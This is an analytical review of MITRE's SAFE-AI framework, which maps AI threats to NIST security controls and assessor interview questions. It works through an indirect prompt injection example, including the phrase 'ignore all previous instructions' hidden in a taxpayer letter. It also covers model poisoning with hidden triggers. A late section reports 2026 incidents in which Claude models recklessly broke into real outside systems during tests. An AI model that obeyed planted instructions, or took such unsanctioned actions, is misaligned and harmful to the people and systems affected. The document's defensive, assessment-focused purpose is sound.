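# SAFE-AI: MITRE's framework for securing AI-enabled systems with NIST security controls

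## What is SAFE-AI, and for whom was it written?

SAFE-AI is a framework for securing government IT systems that contain artificial intelligence. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that runs research centers for federal agencies, published it in April 2025. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) lists ways such a system can be attacked or go wrong by accident, and matches each one to safeguards in the catalog of security controls that federal agencies already use. It also supplies interview questions for the people who check whether those safeguards work.

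SAFE-AI (MITRE product number MP250397) has nine authors: Kressel, Perrella, Reed, Naik, Sidhu, Hu, Booker, Cintron and Huffner. The main text is ten pages long, followed by more than sixty pages of appendices, mostly tables: eighteen pages of threats, three pages listing 100 controls, and thirty-three pages of questions with model answers. MITRE states on the cover that the views are its own and not official government policy, so no agency has to follow them.

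SAFE-AI defines an "AI-enabled system" as an IT system that uses one or more AI technologies to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This includes chatbots built on large language models as well as older machine learning such as spam filters and document classifiers. SAFE-AI excludes fairness, equity, explainability and reliability, which it treats as not directly matters of security. The exclusion is not complete, because bias appears in its table of threats and one of its interview questions is how the system audits its predictions "for fairness and equity".

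### The federal process behind it

To understand SAFE-AI, readers need to know the process it is designed to work with, which comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. NIST's catalog of safeguards is Special Publication 800-53, now in its fifth revision. Each safeguard, or control, has a family code and a number. For instance, AC-06 belongs to the access control family and requires "least privilege", which means users and programs get only the permissions they need for their work. Kressel and colleagues write the same control as AC-06-00, where the last two digits are for numbered extensions.

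No system needs the whole catalog. NIST prescribes three starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems of Low, Moderate and High impact. Impact is the amount of harm a breach or failure would do. Event logging (AU-02) is in all three baselines, least privilege is in the Moderate and High baselines, and penetration testing (CA-08), in which hired attackers try to break in, is only in the High baseline. An agency starts with the baseline that matches its system's impact, then adds or removes controls as needed.

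The procedure around the catalog is the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which NIST laid out in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Federal agencies generally follow it. It has seven steps, and NIST gives each a one-line description. Suppose an agency wants to put a chatbot in front of its case files:

1. Prepare: the agency gets its people and policies ready to manage security and privacy risks.
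2. Categorize: it works out how bad the consequences would be if the case files leaked, changed or became unavailable.
3. Select: it picks controls from SP 800-53 to match the risk.
4. Implement: it puts the controls in place and documents how.
5. Assess: an assessor checks that the controls are there, operate as intended and produce the desired result.
6. Authorize: a senior official decides whether the system may run.
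7. Monitor: the agency keeps watching the controls and the risks for as long as the system is in use.

SAFE-AI adds material to the Prepare, Select and Assess steps and leaves the other four largely alone.

In the sixth step, a senior official called the authorizing official decides whether the system may operate. NIST's *authorizing official* glossary entry says this person formally assumes responsibility for operating the system "at an acceptable level of risk". Control CA-06, reproduced on CSF Tools' *CA-6* page, requires an agency to assign such an official to every system, and the official must authorize the system before it starts operating. This decision is called the "authorization to operate". Some risk always remains after the controls are in place, and the official accepts this "residual risk" on the agency's behalf. The official relies on the assessor's findings, so if the assessor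 never considered whether somebody could tamper with the chatbot's training data, the official accepts that risk without knowing about it.

SAFE-AI draws the other half of its material from ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of how people attack AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS's contents as adversary tactics, techniques and mitigations. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as poisoning training data or planting instructions in text that a language model will read. The entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers and "red teams", who attack systems to test them. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older and widely used catalog of attacks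 on ordinary computer networks.

Kressel and colleagues reproduce ATLAS as a chart with fourteen tactics across the top and highlight the techniques that SAFE-AI addresses. The chart shows the knowledge base as of December 2024, and MITRE has kept adding to it since. ATLAS is written around the attacker. SAFE-AI is an attempt to get from there to a security plan, which has to set out what the defender will do.

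### Who paid for it

SAFE-AI names no sponsor. The best clue is a data-rights notice on the last page, which gives the number of the contract under which MITRE produced the work, TIRNO-99-D-00005. According to HigherGov's *TIRNO99D00005* page, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, this is the Treasury's research-center contract with MITRE. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency inside the Treasury, awarded it in November 1998, and agencies can place orders under it until September 2028. Its services include cybersecurity assessments.

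A federally funded research and development center is an organization that the government funds but does not run, and it gives agencies long-term technical advice. The law bars these centers from manufacturing products or competing with industry, so agencies can trust them with sensitive information. The United States has 42 such centers, and MITRE operates six of them, each with its own sponsor (MITRE, 2025).

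SAFE-AI was written under a Treasury contract, so it probably came out of the Center for Enterprise Modernization, one of MITRE's six R&D centers. That center works for the Treasury and the IRS, with the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Commerce as co-sponsors. The connection is an inference from the contract number, because the document doesn't name the center. Nothing in the document points to the National Security Engineering Center, which works for the Defense Department, now listed on MITRE's *R&D Centers* page as the Department of War.

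SAFE-AI fits a tax agency rather well. It lists Federal Tax Information alongside personal and health data as examples of sensitive information, and mentions it again in an interview question about mapping how a system processes data. The entry on content manipulation, in which someone alters a document so that software misreads it, is about Google DocumentAI, a commercial service for extracting data from scanned documents. The entry on inputs crafted to fool a model warns of what could happen "if forms are sent directly through without an IRS gatekeeper". This mention of the IRS is odd in a general framework, and the list of acronyms doesn't include it. It reads like a leftover from work on a particular system for processing tax forms, though SAFE-AI describes no such project.

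The contract is the Treasury's and the IRS is the most likely customer, but another civil agency could have placed the order. HigherGov lists the contract as open to multiple agencies. In its breakdown of funding by budget account, four IRS accounts make up about 68% and the Census Bureau another 6%. MITRE also offers the center's services to every civil agency, according to its *Center for Enterprise Modernization (CEM)* fact sheet.

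MITRE marked the cover of SAFE-AI "Approved for Public Release; Distribution Unlimited", which means that anyone may have a copy, but the notice at the back restricts its use. The notice allows use by the US government and those acting on its behalf, under the terms of a standard federal contract clause, and requires MITRE's written permission for any other use. An agency, or a contractor assessing a system for one, may therefore use it, but a company that wanted to build the tables into a commercial compliance product should ask MITRE first.

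### The readers and the gap

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI for cybersecurity and AI professionals. Some of these readers secure information systems or write system security plans, the documents that record a system's controls and how they work. Others plan and carry out assessments of those controls, or design system architectures that can withstand attacks on AI. Kressel and colleagues expect technical managers to benefit too, but the tables are for people who already know what a control is and will be of little use to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe to use.

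In early 2025, these readers had to choose controls from SP 800-53, but NIST had not issued a revised version of the catalog for AI-enabled systems. SAFE-AI also says more broadly that NIST "has yet to publish guidance for securing AI systems". This goes too far, because NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and SAFE-AI itself reports that the framework includes "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. But that framework, which is separate from the RMF, is voluntary and helps organizations think about AI risks in general. An assessor can't use it to find out which access controls a language model needs. The narrower complaint about the catalog was fair at the time, and NIST and the Defense Department have both worked on the problem since.

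### Why ordinary assessments might miss AI risks

A missing catalog is only a problem if the existing one, used in the usual way, misses threats. SAFE-AI argues that AI systems often behave non-deterministically, so the same input can produce different outputs, and that assessors whose criteria are based on traditional IT may overlook threats specific to AI. It supports this with three specific points.

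The first is that models are opaque. Training a large language model costs so much that most organizations will take one from a vendor or an open-source project, with "little or no method" of determining the risks of running it. With ordinary software, even the closed products that agencies often buy and can't inspect, somebody can read the source code and see what the program will do on a given input. A neural network's behavior is spread over a huge number of numerical weights, and having all of them doesn't tell an assessor how the model will respond to a prompt nobody has tried. SAFE-AI says much the same in its threat table, where it notes that a model's logic does not allow the scrutiny available for traditional software.

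The second is provenance, meaning where a model and its training data came from. Commercial language models learn from enormous data sets that their vendors describe poorly, so buyers don't know what the data contains. SAFE-AI adds that adversaries now produce their own models with unknown training data and methods, and it names China. SP 800-53 already has a family of controls for supply chain security, but AI adds a new kind of component to trace. An attacker can slip a flaw into the training data that a review of the finished software's code will not find.

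The third point changes how an agency should handle the model itself. Suppose an agency tunes a model on real taxpayer records. Some of that information may be in the weights, and a user may be able to extract it with the right prompts. SAFE-AI concludes that the agency must treat the model as if it were the sensitive information. This is cautious, since a model does not memorize everything it trains on, but the agency usually has no way to show which records the model memorized.

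Kressel and colleagues invoke the Bell-LaPadula model, a classic set of rules for secure systems, which forbids information from flowing from a high-security place to a lower-security one. This conflicts with how software teams work. They normally write code in a loosely guarded development environment and move it through testing to production, where the real data is. If they tuned a model in production and then copied it back to development for further work, taxpayer data would go with it, and a check that looked only for database files would miss it.

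SAFE-AI argues all of this from how AI works. It describes no actual assessment that missed an AI threat, and none of its nine references is a study of one. The reasoning is plausible enough without such evidence, but readers can't tell from SAFE-AI how often or how badly ordinary assessments fail in this way.

### Can an unchanged model leak?

On the third point, SAFE-AI says that if a model runs locally and does not change while it handles sensitive information, "we can be certain that no leakage can occur". A parenthetical note limits this claim to leakage that results directly from this exposure.

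This is right in a narrow sense. For example, when a tax examiner pastes a return into a local model and asks for a summary, the model computes its answer from the text and its weights. Because the weights don't change, someone who later stole the model file would learn nothing about the taxpayer from it.

They might learn a lot from the rest of the system. The return may still be in the examiner's chat history and in a log of prompts that the agency keeps for auditing. If the system saves documents in a store that the model searches when it answers questions, a colleague with no right to see the return could ask a question and get part of it in the answer. Many chat products also save notes about their users and add them to later prompts. This lets the model repeat what a user told it last week, even though its weights haven't changed and it counts as unchanged by the authors' test.

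SAFE-AI's own threat table contains most of the counterexamples, since it lists attacks that don't require the model to learn anything. In the entry on disclosure of sensitive information, SAFE-AI warns that crafted prompts can extract information from connected data sources or from other users. It describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that a plugin sends a user's conversation history to an outside site. It also notes that application logs can expose metadata, such as when requests arrived and from which addresses, and that the combined risk from several components' logs is hard to judge.

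Knowing whether the model has changed helps in deciding how to store and move the model file, but it is a poor way to tell whether a system can leak data. An assessor who hears that the weights are frozen still has to find out where the prompts and outputs go, how long they stay there, and who or what can read them.

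## How does SAFE-AI turn a threat into a list of controls?

SAFE-AI matches threats to controls in a table that fills Appendix C. The table has 40 rows, one for each threat. Each row has a description of the threat (the "AI concern"), four columns of control codes, a note on the residual risk and a related attack technique, usually from ATLAS. An assessor finds the row for a threat and reads off the codes.

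For example, one row covers "loss of models", where an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. Kressel and colleagues write that the main defense is access control, especially over who can write to the model. The controls they list include access enforcement (AC-03), separation of duties (AC-05), least privilege (AC-06), event logging (AU-02) and restrictions on who may change the system (CM-05). Under residual risk, they warn that an insider who already has access can still do damage and that corruption could go unnoticed. The related ATLAS technique is "Erode Model Integrity".

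Some of the 40 threats, such as poisoned training data, are specific to AI. Others, such as missing patches, power failures and physical break-ins, could affect any computer system.

Kressel and colleagues don't explain how they chose the controls for each row. They give no scoring method or test that a control had to pass, so the mapping is expert judgment, and a reader who disagrees with an entry can't check the reasoning behind it. Some links to ATLAS are also loose. For configuration errors, the related technique is "Active Scanning", in which an attacker probes a network for weaknesses. For backup failures, the authors cite a technique from ATT&CK instead.

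### The four system elements

The four columns of codes correspond to four "system elements", the parts into which SAFE-AI divides a system:

- Environment: the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage that the system runs on.
- AI platform: the application software, the AI software and the operating system.
- AI model: the program that takes an input and produces a prediction, recommendation or piece of content.
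- AI data: the data used to train and tune models.

The division is useful because the same control can require different work in each element. AC-06, least privilege, appears in all four columns of the "loss of models" row. For an agency's chatbot, least privilege in the environment means that only a few administrators can log in to the servers. On the platform, it limits what the chatbot's plugins can do, for example by letting a search plugin open only the case files that the current user may see. For the model, it limits who can copy or overwrite the weights file, and for the data, it limits who can add records to the training set. An agency could do one of these well and the others badly, and a single tick next to AC-06 in its security plan would not show the difference.

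Kressel and colleagues call the four elements a comprehensive set and say that every risk must be addressed in at least one of them. But the boundaries between the elements are not always clear. "AI data" means training and tuning data, so it leaves out the questions users type and the documents a chatbot reads while running. The definition of the AI model mentions input data, but only as something the model receives and processes, and the table mostly deals with prompts and documents under the platform. In a chatbot that handles tax returns, these prompts and documents may be the most sensitive data in the system.

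### A worked example: indirect prompt injection

Suppose a taxpayer uploads a letter with a command, written in white on a white background, to ignore all previous instructions and list other people's open cases. An employee wouldn't see the command, but when they ask the chatbot to summarize the letter, the model receives it in the same stream of text as their request. Language models can't reliably distinguish instructions from the text they are asked to work on, so the chatbot may follow the hidden command.

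This is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker never talks to the chatbot, and plants the instructions in something it will read. (SAFE-AI has a separate row for direct injection, where the attacker types the malicious prompt into the chat.) Kressel and colleagues list six controls for the indirect attack, all under the AI platform, and leave the other three columns empty:

- AC-06, least privilege: the chatbot and its plugins get only the access they need. If the chatbot can't open other people's cases, the hidden line achieves little.
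- AU-06, audit record review: staff go through the logs and look for odd behavior, such as the chatbot opening files that nobody asked about. This usually catches the attack after it has happened.
- CM-05, access restrictions for change: only approved people can alter the system, including its plugins. This makes it harder to slip in a malicious plugin, but it does nothing about the letter.
- SI-03, malicious code protection: this normally means antivirus software. SAFE-AI extends it to scanning for injected prompts.
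- SI-04, system monitoring: the agency watches the running system for signs of attack.
- SI-10, information input validation: the system checks an input before using it. This is easy for a date field and hard for a letter, which can contain almost anything.

Some of these controls are more useful than others. Scanning and input validation only work if the system recognizes the malicious text, and an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways. Least privilege limits what the chatbot can do even when nobody notices the attack. An agency should probably start with least privilege, but the table lists the codes alphabetically and doesn't prioritize them.

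The list also omits an obvious control. In SAFE-AI's example, a plugin sends a user's conversation to an outside website. A network rule that blocks connections to unapproved sites could stop this, and SP 800-53 covers such rules under boundary protection (SC-07). That control is among SAFE-AI's 100, but the threat table lists it only for data poisoning.

Kressel and colleagues write that "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be", since prompts can come from any data source that the agency doesn't control. They add that because models are so opaque, a prompt that looks harmless may exploit a flaw that nobody knows about. An authorizing official who reads this will at least know that they are accepting these risks.

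A Moderate-impact system should already have all six controls, so the row adds none to it. AU-06, CM-05, SI-03 and SI-04 are in all three baselines, and AC-06 and SI-10 are in the Moderate and High ones. The row does give the assessor a reason to recheck whether these controls cover the text that a model processes. In an ordinary assessment, for example, an agency could satisfy SI-03 with a virus scanner that doesn't check prompts.

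### How many of the 100 controls are extra?

Appendix D collects the controls into a list of 100, with a column for the NIST baselines that include each one. A count of that column gives:

| Baselines marked in SAFE-AI | Number of controls | In a Moderate system already? | In a High system already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Moderate and High | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate and High | 26 | Yes | Yes |
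| High only | 7 | No | Yes |
| None | 15 | No | No |

Adopting the whole list would add 48 controls to a Low system, 22 to a Moderate one and 15 to a High one. Moderate is a reasonable baseline to count from, since NIST (2026) also assumes it in its draft set of controls for predictive AI.

SAFE-AI is unclear about whether agencies should adopt the whole list. The main text calls the 100 controls "potentially AI-affected", but the appendix says that they "should be included" in the security plans of AI-enabled systems. Forty-eight extra controls would be a lot of work for a low-impact spam filter. It makes more sense to add only the controls that match the system's actual threats. NIST also expects agencies to treat controls outside the baselines this way. In *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, each organization uses "tailoring", the process of adapting a baseline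 to its own needs, to decide whether to add them.

Only 48 of the 52 controls are true baseline controls. The other four come from the program management family: enterprise architecture (PM-07), the insider threat program (PM-12), the privacy program plan (PM-18) and the supply chain risk strategy (PM-30). SAFE-AI marks them as belonging to all three baselines, but NIST describes this family as "not associated with security control baselines". An agency sets these controls up once for the whole organization, whatever the impact level of any one system. The mistake adds little work, because an agency should have the four anyway, but the team behind a single chatbot can't be expected to build an insider threat program.

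The 15 controls outside every baseline are probably the most useful part of the list, since an agency that followed the baselines alone might never consider them. One of them, SI-20 ("tainting"), can help detect data theft but doesn't prevent it. The control's text, reproduced on Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting* page, requires an organization to embed data or capabilities in its systems to find out whether anyone has taken data out. The simplest version is to add fake email addresses to a list. If mail arrives at one of them, the list has leaked. For a model, an agency could include a few invented taxpayers in the training data and later question a suspected copy about them.

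SR-04, provenance, requires records of where a component came from and who has changed it since. It directly addresses a concern raised in SAFE-AI about models and data of unknown origin. However, the appendices are inconsistent about where it applies. The threat table includes SR-04 under AI data in two rows, on the data supply chain and on bias, but in the list of 100 controls it is marked only for the platform and the model. An assessor who used only the list could miss the provenance of the training data.

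CM-14 (signed components) blocks the installation of software without a digital signature that the organization trusts. SAFE-AI applies it to the environment and the platform but not to the model. This is odd, because a model file downloaded from a public website is the sort of component an attacker might replace.

Six of the other twelve control where information goes. Three of these extend the control on information flow (AC-04) by adding human review, detection of information that shouldn't be there, and removal of sensitive or malicious content. The other three cover where outside services such as cloud providers process and store data (SA-09-05), who holds the encryption keys (SA-09-06), and whether the data stays under US jurisdiction (SA-09-08). Another control covers the use of real data during development (SA-03-02), and would apply to an agency that tuned a model on taxpayer records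 before putting it into production.

### Where the mapping falls short

The weakest row covers model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's code, parameters or training data to make it unreliable. Kressel and colleagues recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording what normal data and performance look like, but the only control they list is SR-03, which covers supply chain processes. SR-03 might help if the model was poisoned before the agency bought it, but it is little use against an employee who alters the weights. They warn in the note on residual risk that access controls can't eliminate insider threats, but the row doesn't list any access controls.

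The table is supposed to let people look up a threat and find its controls, but this doesn't work for one of the best-known attacks on AI. An assessor who reads the whole table will find most of the missing controls in other rows. The access controls are in the "loss of models" row, and monitoring and input validation are in the data poisoning row.

The list of 100 omits some important controls. It leaves out continuous monitoring (CA-07), developer testing (SA-11) and the entire incident response family, which covers what an agency does once something has gone wrong. NIST's baselines supply most of these. All three baselines include CA-07 and the main incident response controls, such as handling (IR-04), monitoring (IR-05) and reporting (IR-06). Only the Moderate and High baselines include SA-11, so a Low system would have to add it. Separately from the AI list, Appendix F of SAFE-AI reprints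 a government list for "high value assets", the most critical federal systems, which includes CA-07, SA-11 and several incident response controls.

So a Moderate system will still have these safeguards, but the omission matters. SAFE-AI helps with such a system mainly by showing assessors which familiar controls to re-examine because of AI, and incident response is surely one of them. Staff need to know whether a chatbot that reveals one taxpayer's details to another counts as a reportable breach, and who can switch it off. SAFE-AI's own threat table recommends that agencies monitor continuously for leaks of sensitive information and share details of attacks with incident databases.

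The row on AI bias goes beyond SAFE-AI's official scope, which excludes fairness. There is a case for including bias that an attacker creates by poisoning data, but the row also covers accidental causes such as unrepresentative data. Its controls are a poor fit for either. One is PL-04, "rules of behavior", which in an ordinary system means the rules that users agree to before they get access. It is hard to see how these would keep bias out of a model. PL-04 and CM-02 (baseline configuration) appear in no other row, so they are among the 100 controls only because of a topic that SAFE-AI says it excludes.

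### Errors of fact

Kressel and colleagues reproduce a list of 12 AI risks, from false content to help with making weapons, and credit it to the 2023 NIST AI RMF. The list comes from the Generative AI Profile, a companion document that NIST published in 2024. The error has little effect because the threat table isn't built on those 12 risks. False content and environmental impact, for example, have no rows in the table.

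SAFE-AI also casts doubt on whether a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, would protect against attackers who compromise the process that builds the software. The point is sound, but the example given, the "Solar Winds attack of 2023", has the wrong date. That attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software from the company SolarWinds, came to light in December 2020.

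The row on "insecure deserialization" has a more serious technical problem. Deserialization means rebuilding a program's data from a file, and it is insecure when the file can make the computer run hidden code. This is a danger with AI because some common model file formats allow it, so just loading a downloaded model can run such code. Kressel and colleagues mention remote code in the name of the threat, but they describe prompt attacks and rule-based systems and never mention model files. Their controls are input validation and, strangely, protection against denial of service, though signed components would be a better choice.

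### Excessive agency and the 2026 test incidents

SAFE-AI uses "excessive agency" to describe AI that has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. Its row lists least privilege, separation of duties and least functionality (CM-07), which means turning off whatever a system doesn't need. Kressel and colleagues also recommend human approval "for all actions".

Events in 2026 test this advice. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September by the AI company Anthropic, examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used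 credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

CM-07 fits this case well because the exercises didn't need an internet connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation was already the plan, so an assessor who only read the documentation would have missed the problem. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine would have revealed it in a minute. Human approval would have helped too, but the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and having someone approve every action would defeat much of the purpose of using an autonomous system.

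SAFE-AI is less useful for addressing the models' own part in the incidents. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded after further study that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Several rows in the threat table cover harm without an attacker, such as accidental leaks, unintended bias and errors by automated bots, but none describes a model that takes reckless steps to finish its task. The row on excessive agency comes closest, and its remedy is to limit what the AI is able and allowed to do. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, because the models had been told to hack something and ran without their normal cybersecurity safeguards. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, partly because it could reach the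 company from the exercise network. An agency that gives an AI system network access should check what the system can reach, and not rely on instructions to keep it off other systems.

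## What does SAFE-AI change in a security assessment?

SAFE-AI changes the preparation for an assessment more than the assessment itself. An agency that adopts it brings in AI experts, adds AI threats to its security plan and gives its assessors more questions to ask. The assessors then write up their findings in the same documents as before.

### Before the assessor arrives

SAFE-AI extends four of the 18 tasks in the RMF's Prepare step. Under these extended tasks, an agency should appoint AI experts to help manage the risks, reconsider how much AI risk it will tolerate, use SAFE-AI in its organization-wide risk assessment, and check whether its "common controls", the safeguards it sets up once and shares among many systems, suit AI. For example, a central login service may work as well for a chatbot as for a payroll system, but an agency-wide virus scanner may work less well for the chatbot.

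Setting a risk tolerance is probably the most important of these tasks, because the agency will later have to decide whether the chatbot is safe enough to run. SAFE-AI covers this in one sentence, which refers agencies to the NIST AI RMF. That framework doesn't prescribe a tolerance, so each agency has to set its own.

In the Select step, the agency considers AI threats when it chooses controls, tailors them, allocates them to the four system elements and documents them in its system security plan. It may also need to reword the controls. For example, if the plan describes SI-03 (malicious code protection) as antivirus software on every server, the agency could add a description of how the chatbot checks uploaded letters for hidden instructions.

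In the Assess step, the assessors add SAFE-AI's interview questions to their assessment plan. They still record their findings in a security assessment report, and the agency still lists the problems to fix in a "plan of action and milestones". SAFE-AI does not change the requirements for either document.

Kressel and colleagues describe the other four steps (Categorize, Implement, Authorize and Monitor) as "largely unaffected". This is doubtful for two of the steps, including Categorize, because they argue elsewhere that an agency must treat a model as sensitive if it has learned from sensitive data. A development system that holds a copy of a model tuned on tax returns may therefore need a higher impact level than its owners gave it.

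Monitoring an AI system involves watching for "data drift" as well as intruders. The threat table lists this as a threat, in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the data that the model learned from and its answers get worse. Several rows include a recommendation to test continuously for this kind of change. Yet SAFE-AI doesn't change the monitoring strategy that agencies write during the Select step.

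### When a cloud provider runs the model

If the agency rents its chatbot's model through a cloud service, Kressel and colleagues write, the controls on that service are typically "hybrid". The provider carries out part of a control and the agency does the rest.

The provider would normally guard the data center, patch the servers and protect the model's weights from theft. The agency would decide which employees may use the chatbot, which case files it can open and what they may put in a prompt. Some controls need work from both. For event logging (AU-02), the provider can record when a request came from the agency's account, but the agency has to record which employee sent it and whose file it concerned. An investigator looking into a leak might need both logs.

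If nobody writes down the split, each side can assume the other is doing the work. A provider might offer a filter for malicious prompts that customers have to switch on, while the agency believes it is already running. An assessor who read "inherited from provider" next to SI-03 could then pass a control that nobody operates. SAFE-AI tells agencies to determine exactly which parts they inherit, but it doesn't include a sample split. It also discusses this under Assess, although the work belongs in Select, because by the time of the assessment the agency may have signed a contract that leaves gaps.

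Model updates are a likely gap. In one of SAFE-AI's example answers, staff review changes to an outside model before they go into production. An agency can't do this if the provider updates the model without notice. SAFE-AI's questions about notification agreements (SR-08) cover security compromises but not routine updates. The agency should ask for a fixed version of the model, or for enough notice to test a new one.

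### An interview about prompt injection

SAFE-AI's interview questions fill Appendix E, sorted by control and system element. Suppose an assessor is interviewing the owner of the chatbot that summarizes taxpayers' letters, and wants to know whether a hidden command in a letter could take it over. For the six controls in the threat table's row on this attack, the assessor would find questions like these:

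| Control | What the assessor asks | What the owner fills in |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | What keeps the chat plugin away from sensitive information? What stops the model from having too much autonomy? | The limits, procedures and permissions |
| AU-06, audit record review | What records does the platform create for the chat plugin, and when someone accesses sensitive information? | The kinds of records |
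| CM-05, access restrictions for change | How does the agency authorize changes to the chat plugin? | The method |
| SI-03, malicious code protection | What scans for indirect prompt injections? | The scanning mechanisms |
| SI-04, system monitoring | How does the system detect indirect prompt injections? Who receives the results of AI monitoring? | The methods and the recipients |
| SI-10, information input validation | What checks does the system make before it runs a query or takes an action? How does the agency keep its prompt filters up to date? | The checks and methods |

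These questions help assessors find problems. For example, an owner who has never thought about hidden instructions will struggle to answer the SI-03 question, which reveals a problem that an ordinary question about antivirus software would not.

The questions on AU-06 are weaker. That control is meant to ensure that somebody reads the logs, but the assessor only asks which records exist, so an agency that keeps perfect logs and never reads them could answer easily.

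### Why a good answer may not mean a good defense

Most of the model answers just turn the question into a statement and leave a blank for the details, although Kressel and colleagues introduce them as "detailing specifically how the control should be implemented for AI systems". For example, the model answer on monitoring is that the system detects indirect prompt injections "via [methods]".

Two agencies could fill in that blank very differently. One might search letters for the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which an attacker can avoid by choosing other words. The other might compare each letter's visible text with the text the model receives, and block attempts to open unrelated case files. The second defense is much stronger, but both answers have the form SAFE-AI expects, and the framework gives no threshold for telling them apart.

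Some templates even allow a bad answer. The one for AC-06 has the owner state whether the agency is "[using/not using]" least privilege, but it doesn't mark "not using" as a failure. A competent assessor would know that it is one, but less competent assessors, who have more need of a model answer, may not.

The blanks are there because agencies differ, and NIST's own controls let each agency set some of the details. But NIST also publishes assessment procedures for its controls in a companion guide, SP 800-53A, which give assessors much more guidance. The *SI* page, an online copy of the catalog's system integrity controls with material for assessors, has an example in SI-03. The agency decides how often to scan for malicious code, and the assessor has to determine whether the scans take place, whether the system checks outside files in real time, and whether alerts reach the right people.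 The assessor can look at scan results, update records and configuration settings, or test the scanner itself.

### Asking, looking and trying

Assessors can gather evidence by examining, interviewing or testing, according to NIST's *assessment method* glossary entry. Examining means studying material such as documents, settings and logs. Testing means running part of the system under set conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones, according to the definition reproduced in *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the guide. Interviews help assessors understand a system, clear up uncertainties or locate evidence, according to NIST.

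SAFE-AI mostly supplies interview questions. This is a serious limitation for AI, because an owner can honestly believe that a filter works when it doesn't. Even the questions that mention testing are about tests that other people have run. The assessor asks how often the agency does penetration tests, or how it evaluates the model against attacks, but isn't given a test to perform.

The assessor could easily test the chatbot by uploading fifty letters to a test copy, each with a differently worded hidden instruction to open a dummy case file, and counting how often the chatbot tries to open the file and how often it succeeds. Submitting each letter several times would help, since the outputs can vary.

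A few model answers have more substance:

- To detect poisoned data (SI-04), the agency builds a test set with answers checked by people and compares the model's outputs with it. Staff then analyze any deviations, trace their source and alert the security office.
- To detect tampering (SI-10), the agency uses "hashes", short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it.
- Logs of access to models and data (AU-03) must show at least the time, the person and the action.
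- Maintenance staff (MA-05) have an escort while they work.
- The agency stores AI data (SA-09-08) only within US jurisdiction.

The first two are technical checks, but both can miss a poisoned model. An attacker can poison a model so that it misbehaves only when it sees a particular trigger, and a test set without the trigger won't reveal this. According to the threat table, such "ground truth" data may be incomplete. A hash only shows whether a file has changed since someone calculated the hash, so it will still match if the model was already poisoned when the agency downloaded it.

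Worse, some questions don't address the control they are listed under. AC-07 limits failed login attempts, but its questions are about simultaneous sessions, idle users and deepfakes. CM-14 requires signed components, but the assessor only asks how the agency installs patches. An owner could answer all of these questions fully without mentioning a failed login or a digital signature.

Kressel and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They present the questions as "supplemental assessment criteria" to strengthen the criteria assessors already use, and they want teams to keep working within familiar processes. An assessor who follows SP 800-53A will still examine, test, and ask about failed logins. Adding questions also fits NIST's approach, since NIST (2022) calls its procedures a "starting point" that assessors can tailor.

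The reply is more convincing for ordinary controls than for AI threats. Assessors already know how to test a login page or a virus scanner, but many will not know how to test a chatbot for prompt injection. They most need a supplement for tests like this, but SAFE-AI only gives them a question to ask, without a way to check the answer.

### What reaches the authorizing official

SAFE-AI mentions the authorizing official, who decides whether the system may run, only in its list of acronyms. But the threat table's column on residual risk could help that person see what risks the chatbot would still face with a full set of controls. SAFE-AI warns there, for example, that a trusted supplier may have been compromised without knowing it, and that protection against denial of service can still leave an agency with higher costs or slower service. For "zero-day exploits", which use flaws that the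 defenders don't yet know about, it says that none of the listed controls can eliminate the risk.

The column doesn't include estimates of how likely any of these things are or how much harm they would do. The row on power failures comes closest to a rating, with "little residual risk" if the agency plans properly. SAFE-AI also doesn't offer a rule for deciding which risks to accept. Its definition of residual risk lists "ignore" among an organization's options, which is strange advice for an official who takes formal responsibility for the system.

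SAFE-AI does tell agencies to work on these questions themselves. It asks them, in a note to the interview questions on risk assessment (RA-03), to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed and what its effects might be. It adds in another note, on supply chain strategy (PM-30), that the strategy should define acceptable risks. MITRE could hardly have supplied the figures, since a successful prompt injection matters much less in a chatbot that only reads public leaflets than in one that can open tax returns.

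So the assessor has to turn a general warning into a finding about this system. For example, the assessor could report that the chatbot tried to follow the hidden instruction in six of fifty test letters, that its permissions stopped it from opening the dummy file each time, and that the worst result was a misleading summary. An official could weigh that finding against the agency's risk tolerance, but would get little help from "prompt injection remains possible." SAFE-AI leaves the assessment report unchanged, so it doesn't ensure that the report includes such a finding.

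### The overlay for high-value assets

SAFE-AI's 100 controls don't include CA-06, which requires an authorizing official. Appendix F does list it, among 126 control codes reprinted from an overlay by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their systems. An overlay is a published set of additions and changes that adapts a control baseline to a particular use.

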